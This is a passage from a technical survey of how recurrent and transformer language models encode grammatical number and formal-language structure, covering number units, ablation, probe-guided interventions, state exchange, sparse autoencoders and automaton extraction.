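One of these units, number 1150, closely tracked the link between subject and verb. Its cell state rose from the subject to the main verb and dropped sharply afterwards, even when a relative clause with its own verb came between them. The unit resembles a hypothesis function, as described earlier, that marks the span of words between the subject and its verb.

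Unit 1150 also has exceptionally strong connections to the gates of both number units. The table compares its weights with all the other recurrent weights into the same gates, measured in standard deviations from the mean.

| Connection from unit 1150 | Plural unit (776) | Singular unit (988) |
|---|---|---|
| To the forget gate | 8.1 | 11.2 |
| To the add gate | −16.2 | −7.2 |

While unit 1150 is positive, it pushes the number units' forget gates towards 1 and their add gates towards 0, so these units keep the number they have stored. When it turns negative after the verb, it has the opposite effect, and the number units can store a new number. Lakretz and colleagues conclude that superficial shortcuts can't entirely explain agreement in this network.

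The evidence for this control mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the number units. A gate adds up inputs from many units, so one large weight doesn't determine its value. Ablating unit 1150 alone didn't bring accuracy down to chance. Either other units can keep the gates near their usual values, or the number units still work when the gates are somewhat inaccurate. A more direct test would be to set unit 1150 to a negative value at "near the cars" and check whether the number units then store the number of "cars".

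### Nested sentences in networks and people

Results from one network might be an accident of its training. Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) therefore repeated the search in Italian in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*. They used Gulordava and colleagues' Italian LSTM and 19 more networks that differed only in their random starting weights. They ranked the units by how much damage ablating each one alone caused, then ablated the top one, the top two, and so on up to the top ten.

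When a plural subject was followed by a singular distractor, removing two units reduced average accuracy to chance, and removing more reduced it to around 10%. Loss of information alone should have reduced accuracy only to chance, about 50%. Instead, the networks chose singular verbs in most cases, which means that all 20 had a singular default. In 19 of the networks, the most important unit used its gates in the way described above, but the networks encoded number differently. Seven used one unit with opposite signs for singular and plural, while in the others the unit marked only one of the two. The networks also had separate units for gender agreement, where the researchers found no default.

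Finding so few number units led to the prediction that the network would sometimes fail to track two subjects at once. In the Italian equivalent of "The son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids", the long-range number units are storing the number of "son" when the network reads "girl". The short-range units can't carry the number of "girl" to "loves" because they switch to the number of "fathers". The network should therefore fail on "loves" but succeed on "avoids", even though "avoids" is further from its subject.

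As predicted, when the two subjects differed in number, Gulordava and colleagues' Italian network did worse than chance on the inner verb, usually giving it the number of the main subject, but better than chance on the main verb. It also did better than chance on the inner verb when nothing separated that verb from its subject, as the short-range units would allow. It made almost no errors when one clause followed another instead of being nested in it.

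The researchers derived this pattern from the units before testing it, so it is good evidence for their account of this network. But the pattern doesn't hold for every LSTM. Marvin and Linzen's English network showed the reverse in shorter nested sentences, doing far better on the inner verb than on the main one. Lakretz and colleagues chose Italian partly because Gulordava's Italian network handles nesting better than the English one.

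They then ran an experiment with 61 Italian-speaking students, who read sentences one word at a time and reported violations. Missing a verb with the wrong number counted as an error. Like the network, people had more trouble with the inner verb than the main verb when the two subjects differed in number. But putting extra words between the inner subject and its verb didn't significantly increase this effect, and people stayed slightly above chance where the network fell below it (p = 0.028). The researchers suggest that people might hold two grammatical numbers at once but not three. Since the students judged sentences while the network chose between verb forms, it is better to compare their patterns of errors than their error rates.

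### Moving a state along a probe's gradient

A feature spread over hundreds of units is hard to ablate without damaging much else. The weights of a trained probe form a direction in the state space, so a researcher can instead push the state along that direction and let the network continue.

For a logistic probe with weights w, let p be the predicted probability that the subject is plural and y the correct label, 1 for plural and 0 for singular. The gradient of the usual training loss with respect to the state is (p − y)w, so one step towards the correct label is

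$$h' = h + \eta\,(y - p)\,w$$

where η sets the size of the step. Take a state with two units, h = (0.1, 0.4), a probe with w = (2, −1) and no constant, and a plural subject. The probe gives p = σ(−0.2) ≈ 0.45. With η = 0.5, the new state is about (0.65, 0.13), and the probe now gives 0.76. A state that the probe already classifies confidently and correctly hardly moves.

Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, applied this method to the same English LSTM that Lakretz and colleagues later studied. To find where to intervene, they first took sentences with five words between the subject and verb, the third of which was a distractor. They trained a separate probe on the cell state at each position from subject to verb, then tested each probe at all the other positions.

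Probes trained at the subject or the verb did poorly at other positions, while those trained between them worked throughout that span. The researchers concluded that the network stores grammatical number in at least two ways, in a short-lived form around the subject and a more stable form over the following words. This resembles the later division into short-range and long-range units, though the two analyses used different methods. In sentences where the network chose the wrong verb form, the probes were less accurate at the subject, before any distractor had appeared.

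Giulianelli and colleagues therefore changed the network's state at the subject. They trained probes on the hidden and cell vectors of both layers, moved these vectors one step towards the correct label, and then ran the network on the rest of the sentence. On Gulordava and colleagues' test, accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on the original sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on the nonsense ones. The first gain is only three of the 41 original sentences, so the second, about 18 of 369, deserves more weight.

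The change had few side effects. The network's perplexity on a small corpus stayed about the same. In the sentence "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests", the score for the wrong form "suggest" fell from −5.70 to −6.44, while the scores of the words before the verb changed by less than 0.03. The correction also lasted beyond the word where it was made, since probes at later words became more accurate, including probes on the gates, which the researchers had not changed directly.

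The gain in accuracy is evidence that the probes found something that affects the choice of verb. It doesn't show that the network normally relies on exactly this direction. Moving the states by the same distance in random directions would show how much of the gain is specific to the probe, and moving them towards the wrong label should lower accuracy. The method can't be used to improve the network in ordinary use because it requires the correct grammatical number in advance.

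The results also leave it unclear where errors begin. In Giulianelli and colleagues' sentences, which came from Wikipedia, the number information seemed to be corrupted from the subject onwards, but Lakretz and colleagues found the correct number in the long-range units even when the network made an error. The findings may differ because the studies used different sentences, or because a probe on a whole layer may rely heavily on the short-range units. Applying both methods to the same errors could resolve the disagreement.

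If changing the hidden state along the gradient has no effect, the step may be too small, or the probe may have learned a direction that the network does not use. Later words may also overwrite the change. Testing several step sizes and positions helps distinguish these explanations.

### Removing a direction

Instead of pushing the state, a researcher can remove everything a linear probe reads from it. This means subtracting the part of the state that lies along w:

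$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\,w$$

After this change, w · h′ is 0 for every sentence, so the probe gives the same answer regardless of the subject. Removing a single unit is a special case in which w has one non-zero weight.

After researchers remove one direction that encodes grammatical number, a new probe may still find number along another. They can remove that direction too and repeat until no linear probe does better than chance. If agreement accuracy then drops sharply while other predictions stay the same, the network probably used the removed information. Each removal also deletes anything else encoded along that direction, such as whether a word is a noun, so researchers should compare the result with that of removing the same number of random directions.

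If a network still gets agreement right after one direction is removed from its hidden state, the obvious explanation is that the state holds another copy of the grammatical number. If it does so even when no linear probe can recover the number, the network may store it in a nonlinear form.

### Exchanging states between sentences

Ablation and removal can produce states that the network never reaches by itself. Exchanging states reduces this problem by taking the new values from the network's state on another sentence. For example, a researcher runs the network on "The keys to the cabinet" and on "The key to the cabinet", then copies part of the state after "cabinet" from one run to the other.

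In a purely recurrent network, only copying part of the hidden state can test whether a feature is used. If the whole state is copied, the update equation guarantees that the second run continues exactly like the first. If copying one unit from the plural sentence changes the prediction from "is" to "are", that unit is enough to determine the choice in this context. Copying everything except that unit tests whether it is necessary. If the verb still changes, other units carry enough information without it.

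When the information lies along a combination of units, the researcher first rotates the state with a matrix R, so that the feature occupies a few coordinates. If a is a vector with a 1 for each coordinate to copy and a 0 for the others, the new state is

$$h' = R^{\top}\big(a \odot R\,h_{\text{source}} + (1-a) \odot R\,h_{\text{base}}\big)$$

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) used this method on GRUs that had to memorise up to nine random symbols, drawn from a set of 30, and repeat them in order. The task does not involve grammar, but the study shows how this kind of search can fail. The GRUs had between 48 and 1,024 hidden units, and all learned the task.

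The researchers trained both R and the assignment of coordinates to positions so that the exchanges would succeed. For example, they might take the state after "X d Y c" and copy in the coordinates for the first and third positions from the state after "b 4 a 1". If the network stores each position separately, it should then produce "b d a c". They also tried storing neighbouring symbols in pairs. The table gives percentage accuracy on the repeat task, then after each type of intervention.

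| Hidden units | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat task, no intervention | 95 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Linear exchange, single symbols | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| Linear exchange, pairs of symbols | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Change by magnitude | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

Linear exchanges worked in the largest networks but failed completely in the two smallest, even though those two repeated nearly every sequence correctly. The method itself probably did not cause the failure, because it worked on small control networks that did not receive their own previous output as input.

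The small networks distinguished symbols by size instead of direction. Their gates closed gradually, so each new symbol entered the state on a smaller scale than the one before. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, since each symbol forms a layer. Similarly, the decimal 0.37 stores a 3 and a 7, but no linear function of a decimal returns its second digit. To get the 7, one has to read off the 3 and subtract 0.3. But anyone who knows the scale can change the 7 to a 4 by adding (4 − 7) × 0.01.

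The successful intervention did the same with vectors. To replace symbol A with symbol B at position j, the researchers added a scaled difference of two learned vectors:

$$h' = h + s_j\,(e_B - e_A)$$

The scale s_j depends only on the position. The method also worked in the large networks, as did linear exchange, so success with one kind of intervention doesn't show that the network has only the corresponding kind of code.

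A network is less likely to need a size-based code for grammatical number, because number in English has only two values and Gulordava and colleagues' LSTMs have plenty of room for a separate unit or direction. Such a code is more plausible for nested clauses, where a network that tracked several unfinished subjects would have to store, in order, whether each was singular or plural. If a linear search found only the outermost subject's number, a researcher might wrongly conclude that the others were missing.

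### Agreement features in transformers

Recent work on transformers has also found units that affect agreement, but in far larger groups. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025, *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*) studied seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. For each of the 67 constructions in BLiMP, they selected the 1% of units whose activity differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. In GPT2-XL, the smallest of the models, 1% is 768 units.

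Ablating the selected units lowered accuracy on new pairs by an average of 7.6 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for random units. The effect varied greatly between models, from 20.9 points in Gemma to 0.8 in DeepSeek. Selecting units separately on two halves of the data gave largely the same units for each construction, with an overlap of 63% to 95%. But accuracy didn't drop more after ablation where the overlap was higher, so how reliably units respond to a construction is a poor predictor of how much the model's accuracy depends on them.

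Subject–verb agreement, determiner–noun agreement, and agreement between words like "themselves" and their antecedents had 15% to 23% of their selected units in common. They shared only 6% to 8% with other constructions, and the overlap expected by chance was 1%. Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that agreement is a real category for these models. They report the same pattern in Russian and Chinese.

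These units may not have the same function as the LSTM's number units, because they were selected by their activity at the end of the sentence, after the error. In a left-to-right model, a unit's reaction to a wrong verb comes too late to help predict that verb, although the unit may have another function at earlier words. The method could therefore select units that respond to agreement errors as well as units that encode number.

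*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, by Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), follows number from the noun to the verb, mainly in the small transformer Pythia-70m. They didn't examine single units. They trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a vector as a combination of a few features from a very large set. If z holds the strengths of the features, then in outline

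$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_e h + b), \qquad \hat h = W_d\,z$$

where TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training makes ĥ as close to h as possible. Each feature then corresponds to a direction that researchers can strengthen or remove.

Solinsky and Pakhomov found features for plural nouns, for plural main subjects and for producing a plural verb. Removing the plural features from a plural subject made the model produce singular verbs, and adding them to a singular subject made it produce plural ones. The corresponding singular features had less effect. They infer that the model marks plural and treats singular as the absence of a mark, and they report similar results for Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b. Lakretz's Italian networks and Jumelet and colleagues' analysis of the English LSTM also suggest that singular is the default, so this default doesn't seem to depend on recurrence.

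One of their features shows how a positive result can mislead. When they set it to a high value just before the verb in sentences with a relative clause, such as "The dogs that the woman sees", it strongly and consistently promoted plural verbs. But its normal values in such sentences followed the number of the noun inside the clause, not the main subject. The model therefore doesn't use this feature to make the main verb agree. Solinsky and Pakhomov now assign a role to a feature only if changing it changes the verb and its normal values separate the singular from the plural sentences in question.

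### Newer recurrent models

Giulianelli, Lakretz and their colleagues studied LSTMs, so their findings don't establish how Mamba, RWKV or xLSTM store grammatical number. Csordás and colleagues chose GRUs partly to help explain state-space models.

Researchers can apply ablation, probe-guided changes and state exchange to these models. Size-based codes are also worth checking for, because these models typically multiply their old state by a decay factor at each step, which can leave older and newer content on different scales. In a hybrid, even exchanging the whole recurrent state might not change the verb, because grammatical number can also reach it through the attention layers.

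## Comparing networks with the grammars that generated their data

When a language model trained on English matches a treebank poorly, the model may not have learned syntax, or the annotators may have followed a different syntactic theory. An artificial language removes this doubt because the researcher writes the grammar, generates strings from it, and trains the network on them. The researcher can then check any claimed match symbol by symbol. The grammar can also generate as many new test strings as needed, including strings far longer than those in the training data.

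A network may not learn the grammar that generated its training data. A simpler rule may fit the same strings, as when units trained to detect a nesting depth of 4 learned to detect the character "4". Most languages also have many possible grammars, though the simplest class of languages has a standard machine to compare the network with.

### Automata and equivalent prefixes

A deterministic finite automaton has a finite set of states, including a start state and some accepting states. A transition function δ gives the next state for every combination of state and symbol:

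$$q_t = \delta(q_{t-1}, x_t)$$

A finite automaton updates its state in the same form as a recurrent network, except that the network's state is a vector of real numbers. The automaton accepts a string if it is in an accepting state after reading the string. A language is regular if some finite automaton accepts exactly the strings in it.

Many automata accept the same language, since one can always add duplicate states. The minimal automaton has the fewest states, and it is unique apart from the names of the states. Its states follow from the language L itself. Two prefixes u and v are equivalent if no continuation w separates them:

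$$u \sim v \iff \text{for every } w,\ uw \text{ and } vw \text{ are both in } L \text{ or both outside it}$$

Each class of equivalent prefixes is one state of the minimal automaton. For the language of all strings of 0s and 1s that don't contain 000, the table shows whether each prefix is in the language by itself and with one or two zeros added to the end.

| Prefix | Alone | Followed by 0 | Followed by 00 |
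|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | yes | yes | yes |
| 0 | yes | yes | no |
| 00 | yes | no | no |
| 000 | no | no | no |

All four rows differ, so the automaton needs at least four states. It needs no more, because every other prefix is equivalent to one of these. For example, 001 is equivalent to the empty prefix, since the 1 ends the run of zeros. (With probabilities of continuations in place of acceptance, the same idea extends to language models.)

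The update equation implies that a network that recognises a language perfectly must have different hidden states after prefixes that are not equivalent, but it can also have different hidden states after equivalent ones. This is why the small networks in *Finite State Automata and Simple Recurrent Networks* could recognise every string without matching the grammar's nodes.

### Parity

The parity language contains the strings with an even number of 1s. Its minimal automaton has two states, "even" and "odd". A 0 leaves the state unchanged and a 1 switches it.

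A recurrent network with two units can do the same. Let step(z) be 1 if z is positive and 0 otherwise, and let a and b be the two units:

$$a_t = \mathrm{step}(a_{t-1} - b_{t-1} + x_t - 0.5)$$
$$b_t = \mathrm{step}(a_{t-1} - b_{t-1} + x_t - 1.5)$$

Starting from (0, 0), the network can reach three hidden states:

| Hidden state (a, b) | After reading 0 | After reading 1 | Automaton state |
|---|---|---|---|
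| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | Even |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | Odd |
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | Even |

The first and last rows have the same transitions, so those two hidden states correspond to one state of the automaton. The readout a − b is 0 for even and 1 for odd. In a trained network with smooth units, each hidden state in the table would be a cluster of nearby points.

Grouping these hidden states by distance would give the wrong automaton. The two "even" states are √2 apart, but each is 1 away from the "odd" state, so an algorithm forming two clusters would put the odd state with one of the even ones. The correct grouping depends on where each state leads.

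In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) trained a simple recurrent network with 100 units on the parity of all strings of up to 10 symbols, to see how such states form during training. They extracted an automaton at successive points in training, treating each distinct hidden state of the network as a state of the automaton. The automaton first grew into a tree with a separate branch for every training string. When the training error reached zero, its states began to merge. Once the automaton was finite, the network generalised to much longer strings, in tests on strings of up to 10,000 symbols.

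They attribute this to the output depending continuously on the hidden state. If two prefixes require the same outputs and the network already handles one correctly, moving the other's hidden state closer to that prefix's hidden state reduces the error. A mathematical model of two nearby states predicts that they merge only if the correct outputs agree after every continuation in the training data. All 103,460 pairs that merged met this condition. The model also predicts that the hidden states of short prefixes may stay separate, which leaves redundant states like the two even ones above.

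Recurrent networks and transformers also differ on parity. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct*, note that recurrent networks with fixed numerical precision can recognise every regular language, while comparable transformers can recognise only some. Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks*, trained an LSTM and a transformer on strings from an automaton with probabilities on its transitions. One branch of the automaton produced only strings of a's, and the other produced parity strings. As parity strings became more common in the training data, the transformer's error on the "odd" state levelled off, while the LSTM's fell to about a tenth of that level.

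The same experiments show that artificial data can mislead too. Making the parity branch more probable gives the network more parity strings, but also changes the average length of the strings, so either could explain a change in performance. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues developed a way to sample strings that sets how often the automaton uses a given transition without changing the automaton's probabilities. Across many random automata, the uncontrolled comparison showed the opposite trend from the controlled one.

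### Extraction by clustering

When researchers don't know which automaton a network has learned, they can try to build one from its hidden states. Giles, Miller and colleagues, in *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, described a simple method in the early 1990s for networks whose units have values between 0 and 1:

1. Divide the range of each unit into q equal intervals. With N units, this divides the state space into q^N regions.
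2. Start in the region that contains the network's initial state. Give the network each possible symbol and record which region it moves to.
3. Treat each new region as a state of the automaton and repeat step 2 from there until no new regions appear. A state is accepting if the network's output unit is on.
4. Merge equivalent states with a standard minimisation algorithm.

With q = 2, the parity network above has four regions and reaches three of them, and the last step reduces these to two.

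Because the choice of q can change the result, Giles and colleagues tried several values on several networks and chose the smallest automaton that appeared most often. To test this method, they had a program generate a random 10-state automaton that they did not look at. They trained four networks, two with 6 hidden units and two with 10, on 1,000 of its strings, and three learned the training data. The correct automaton appeared for one 10-unit network at q = 2 and for the 6-unit network that learned the data at q = 2, 3 and 4. Other values of q gave automata that were all different and usually had more than 100 states.

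The networks still misclassified some of the 65,535 strings of up to 15 symbols, usually under 1%, while the extracted automaton classified all of them correctly. This is an advantage for someone who wants the grammar, but it makes the automaton an inaccurate description of the network on the strings that the network misclassified.

The number of regions is a more practical problem. A network with 50 units has 2^50 (about a million billion) regions even at q = 2.

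### Extraction with queries and counterexamples

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, used L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987, to avoid fixing the regions in advance. L* learns an automaton from answers to two kinds of query: whether a string belongs to the language, and whether a proposed automaton is correct. If the automaton is wrong, the answer must include a counterexample, a string that the automaton misclassifies. Weiss and colleagues took the answers from the trained network.

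Suppose a network has learned to reject strings containing 000. L* first tests the empty string, 0 and 1. The network accepts all three, so L* proposes an automaton with a single state that accepts everything. The string 000 is a counterexample, so L* tests continuations from it, such as 00, after different prefixes. The network accepts 00 after the empty prefix but rejects it after 0, so the two prefixes need different states. Further queries fill in the four rows of the earlier table, and L* proposes the correct automaton.

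Checking a proposed automaton is difficult because there are infinitely many strings. Weiss and colleagues divide the network's state space into regions, starting with just one, and follow the network and the proposed automaton in parallel. Suppose prefixes u and v lead to the same region but to different states of the automaton. L* always proposes minimal automata, so for some continuation w the automaton accepts only one of uw and vw. The researchers then run both strings through the network. If the network's output differs from the automaton's on either string, that string is a counterexample. If the outputs match on both, the region is too coarse, and a classifier splits it so that the hidden states after u and v fall on different sides. The search ends when no conflicts remain or time runs out. Even without conflicts, the automaton may differ from the network on strings that the search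 did not reach.

The usual benchmark is a set of seven languages over 0 and 1 from a 1982 paper by Tomita. One consists of strings without 000, another of strings of only 1s, and another of strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s. The minimal automata for the seven languages have up to five states. Weiss and colleagues trained a two-layer GRU with 100 units on each language and extracted the correct automaton from each network in under two seconds.

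They also extracted automata from networks trained on random 10-state automata over three symbols. The extracted automata agreed with the networks on more than 99% of strings, even at a length of 1,000. When they instead divided each unit's range into two intervals, as Giles and colleagues had, they did not get a complete automaton for these networks within 1,000 seconds, and the partial automata often had over 60,000 states.

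Counterexamples can also expose errors that ordinary tests miss. One LSTM classified simple email addresses with 100% accuracy on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings, but the method soon revealed that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign.

Methods based on similar hidden states have also improved. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) describes a method that starts with a tree of observed strings. It merges two states of the tree if the network makes the same accept-or-reject decision at both and the hidden states point in similar directions. On the Tomita languages, the resulting automata had one to four states and agreed with the networks on every test string. The method also works when the inputs are numbers instead of symbols from a finite alphabet. Each transition then carries an interval, such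 as 0 to 10. The researcher has to choose in advance how to divide up the inputs, and if the division is too coarse, the automaton can't represent the network faithfully.

### Kolen's objection

In *Fool's Gold* (1994), Kolen gave two arguments that extraction can produce a finite automaton even when the network doesn't work like one.

Small differences between hidden states can grow, which is a problem for methods that group nearby hidden states into one state. Kolen described a network with three recurrent units that outputs A or B depending on the sign of one of them, and started it from 1,000 hidden states within 0.01 of a single point. At first, all 1,000 gave the same outputs. At the seventh step, some gave A and others B, and by the fiftieth the hidden states had spread over the whole area that the network visits. A method that put the starting points in one region would treat them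 as one state even though they lead to different outputs, and using smaller regions would only delay the problem.

Kolen's other argument is that the researcher's bias, in this case the choice of regions, determines which kind of machine a physical system appears to be. In the example, a dot moves around a circle at constant speed, and at regular intervals an observer writes "l" if the dot is on the left and "r" if it is on the right. This produces runs such as rrrlll, in which the numbers of r's and l's differ by at most one. Sentences from dots of every speed form a language that no finite automaton can recognise, because the runs can be of any length, but a context-free grammar can generate it. If the observer divides the circle into three parts instead, the runs of r, c and l must all have nearly the same length, and no context-free grammar can generate that language, even though the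 dots move as before.

The example of the dots is a weaker objection to automata extracted from trained recognisers, because a network trained to accept or reject strings has its own output, whereas someone has to define an output for a dot. The equivalence of prefixes depends only on the network's output. Kolen accepts this definition of a state but objects that methods that cluster hidden states by position ignore it. The method of Weiss and colleagues largely answers this objection, because every state in their automaton is based on strings that the network classifies differently. But the automaton describes only which strings the network accepts, so two networks that accept the same strings could have the same automaton even if their hidden states were organised quite differently.

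The argument about growing differences depends on how trained networks behave. When Giles and colleagues trained a network on the language without 000, the minimised automaton settled at four states for every q they tried. This suggests that the regions had little influence once the network had learned the language. There is also a theoretical reply. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (Ginn, Palmer and Hulden, 2026) reports that Casey proved in 1996 that a recurrent network must organise its state space to correspond to the automaton if it robustly learns a regular language.

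Not every trained network is robust enough for this theorem to apply. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, attribute failures on long strings to hidden states that don't stay stable. Yet the networks in *First-Order Recurrent Neural Networks and Deterministic Finite State Automata*, trained only on short strings, often classified every test string of up to 1,000 symbols correctly. Das and Mozer built clustering into training, so that each hidden state moved towards one of a finite set. Kolen saw such changes to training as a bias towards finite-state solutions, so finding an automaton in these networks is weak evidence about ordinary ones.

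Ginn and colleagues deliberately use a similar bias to build finite-state transducers, which are automata that also produce output, such as one that turns "cat" into "cats". They train simple recurrent networks with a penalty that limits how much each step can magnify differences between hidden states. They then cluster the hidden states and split any cluster in which the same symbol leads to conflicting outputs or destinations.

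On word inflection, the resulting transducers were as accurate as ones written by linguistics students for Cebuano (86.5%) and Tajik (93.8%), but much less accurate for Swahili (52.6% against 100%). Their accuracy was generally lower on predicting pronunciation and modernising historical spelling. This may be because the correct output for a letter can depend on later letters, which the network has not yet read.

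### When the match is to a coarser automaton

Researchers who know a language's minimal automaton can train a probe to predict the automaton's state from the network's hidden state. Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019) did this in *Representing Formal Languages* for about 500 random regular languages whose automata had up to 14 states. For each language, they generated 1,000 strings, half in the language and half outside it, and trained a network to tell them apart.

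Linear probes did as well as nonlinear ones, but their accuracy was generally not very high, and it fell as the automata grew. Michalenko and colleagues then merged the automaton's states in pairs, each time choosing the merger that gave the highest probe accuracy. Any merger makes the task easier, and accuracy reaches 100% when only one state is left, so they compared their mergers with random ones. The chosen mergers reached 90% accuracy in fewer steps than the random ones.

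They also checked transitions, since a probe could identify states correctly without the network moving between them as the automaton does. If F is the network's update and f is the probe, the two routes to the next automaton state should agree:

$$f(F(h, x)) = \delta(f(h), x)$$

The left side updates the network and then applies the probe, while the right side applies the probe and then updates the automaton. After a few mergers, with the merged states counted as one, the two sides usually matched.

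The mergers often made sense. In a language of simple email addresses, the first mergers joined states that read a run of letters from a to d at different places in the address. In a language of dates, they joined states at the same position in the string. Michalenko and colleagues conclude that the networks learn a coarser version of the minimal automaton, one that accepts every string in the language and some others.

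However, this conclusion raises a difficulty, because for any two states of a minimal automaton, some continuation is accepted from one but not the other. A network whose hidden states were the same for both would therefore misclassify some strings. Either the networks made such errors, which is possible because they only had to reach a threshold accuracy, or their hidden states differed in a way that the probes missed. Testing the networks on strings that the coarser automaton wrongly accepts would help show which explanation is right.

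### Counting brackets

No finite automaton can recognise balanced brackets of unlimited depth. The prefixes "(", "((", "(((" and so on each need a different number of closing brackets, so each belongs to a different class, and there are infinitely many classes.

An LSTM can handle one type of bracket by counting. One coordinate of its cell state can store the number of unclosed brackets if the coordinate's forget and add gates are at 1 and its candidate content is 1 for "(", −1 for ")" and 0 for everything else. A GRU can't count in this way, because its new state is a weighted average of the old state and a candidate between −1 and 1, so its values can't grow beyond that range.

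The LSTM's counter is imperfect because the sigmoid never reaches 1. If the forget gate is 0.99, an opening bracket followed by 100 letters leaves a count of 0.99^100 ≈ 0.37. The closing bracket then brings the count to about −0.64 instead of 0. With a forget gate of 0.9999, the count before the closing bracket would still be 0.99. A network can therefore be accurate at the lengths it was trained on and fail on longer strings. Large counts are also hard to use, because the cell state passes through a tanh before it affects the output. The tanh of 3 is 0.995 and the tanh of 4 is 0.999, so the output can easily depend on whether any bracket is open, but not on whether three or four are.

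When there are several types of bracket, the network has to keep track of the order in which they opened, not just count them. In `([)]`, the counts for round and square brackets both return to 0, but the brackets cross. Agreement in nested clauses, as in "The senator that the boys like smiles", poses the same problem.

Remembering order requires many more states. For brackets up to 10 deep, a counter needs 11 states, while remembering the order of two types of bracket takes 2^11 − 1 = 2,047. In principle, a single number can store all the open brackets at different scales, as in the small GRUs of Csordás and colleagues. With "(" as 1, "[" as 2 and the latest bracket first, "([" becomes 0.21. Opening a bracket divides the number by ten and adds a digit in front. Closing one removes the first digit and multiplies the rest by ten, which also multiplies any error by ten. The outermost brackets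 are lost first because they are in the smallest decimal places.

Simple recurrent networks can also learn some non-regular languages. In *Representation Beyond Finite States*, Wiles, Blair and Bodén explain this by how the activations move through the state space, rather than by a fixed set of regions that stand for states.

### Extracting nested structure

Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU and an LSTM on strings of letters and round brackets nested up to 11 deep. Each automaton that L* proposed was correct up to a certain depth, and each counterexample increased this depth by one. For the GRU, the counterexamples began with `))`, `(())` and `((()))`. Both extractions reached a depth of 8 within the 400 seconds allowed, so the networks may handle deeper nesting. The GRU had made no errors on about 44,600 training strings, but the extraction found an unbalanced string that the network accepted.

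A single recursive grammar rule covers all these depths, so a method that extracts grammars should give a shorter description. *Learning of Tree Automata Applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (da Silva and Yovine, 2026) extends a version of L* that represents each string as a tree, with every opening bracket as a node and its matching closing bracket below it. The algorithm learns a tree automaton, which assigns states to the nodes of a tree instead of to positions in a string, and then converts it into a grammar.

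The earlier version of this method, VPL*, tested the network only on strings with matching brackets and assumed that it rejected all others. Da Silva and Yovine also test strings with unmatched brackets. If the network accepts any of these, no grammar of the assumed kind can describe the network completely.

One test used an artificial target that accepts every string. The earlier version of the method learned a tree automaton with only two states, because it left out strings with unmatched brackets. The new version needed 21. For a transformer trained on one type of bracket, the earlier version learned 2 states and the new one up to 53. As in Kolen's example of the dots, the grammar looked simple partly because of what the observer had chosen to examine. The method needs only the network's accept-or-reject decisions, so it also applies to recurrent networks.

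### Why every real network is a finite automaton

Computers store each number in a fixed number of bits, so a real network has only finitely many possible hidden states. Bergsträßer and colleagues state the consequence precisely. A recurrent network whose state consists of D numbers of k bits each is a finite automaton with at most

$$2^{kD}$$

states. The state of Gulordava and colleagues' English LSTM consists of 2,600 numbers, counting the hidden and cell vectors of both layers. At 32 bits each, the bound is 2^83,200, a number with more than 25,000 digits.

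Strictly speaking, no real network can recognise balanced brackets of every depth, but this limit rarely matters in practice. A network that uses standard 32-bit floating-point numbers can count in steps of one up to 2^24, or about 16.8 million, far beyond the depth at which an imperfect forget gate causes errors.

A small automaton and an imperfect counter predict different errors, so experiments can test which better describes a network. An automaton with states for eight levels of brackets fails at the ninth level, even if the string is short. A counter with a forget gate slightly below 1 can fail on a single pair of brackets if enough letters separate them.

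## Describing network states by what they do

An automaton extracted from a network shows which state each symbol leads to and which output follows, without using grammatical labels. Researchers can take the same approach to networks that read ordinary text by asking where the hidden state goes if no new words arrive, how each word moves it, and which differences between states affect the output. The answers form a functional description, which describes a hidden state by its effects on later states and on the output.

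### Fixed points and line attractors

Suppose a network stops receiving words, so that its input is a vector of zeros, but keeps applying its update. A fixed point is a state that this update leaves unchanged:

$$h^* = f(h^*, 0)$$

A fixed point is an attractor if nearby states move towards it. A line attractor is a line of fixed points. States near the line move back to it, and states on the line stay where they are, so a position on the line can store a number.

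An invented network with two units, a and b, has this property:

$$a_t = a_{t-1} + v(x_t), \qquad b_t = \tfrac12\, b_{t-1} + n(x_t)$$

Here v is 1 for "good", −1 for "bad" and 0 for other words, while n is 1 for "not" and 0 for other words. Without input, a keeps its value and b halves at each step. Every state with b = 0 is therefore a fixed point, and a records how many more times "good" has appeared than "bad".

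The update of a trained network is more complicated, but linearisation can approximate it near a chosen point, much as a tangent approximates a curve. If Δh is the difference between the state and a fixed point, then

$$\Delta h_t \approx J_{rec}\,\Delta h_{t-1} + J_{inp}\,x_t$$

The matrix J_rec contains the effect of a small change in each unit on every unit one step later, and J_inp does the same for each coordinate of the input. A word followed by k words contributes J_rec^k J_inp x to the final state.

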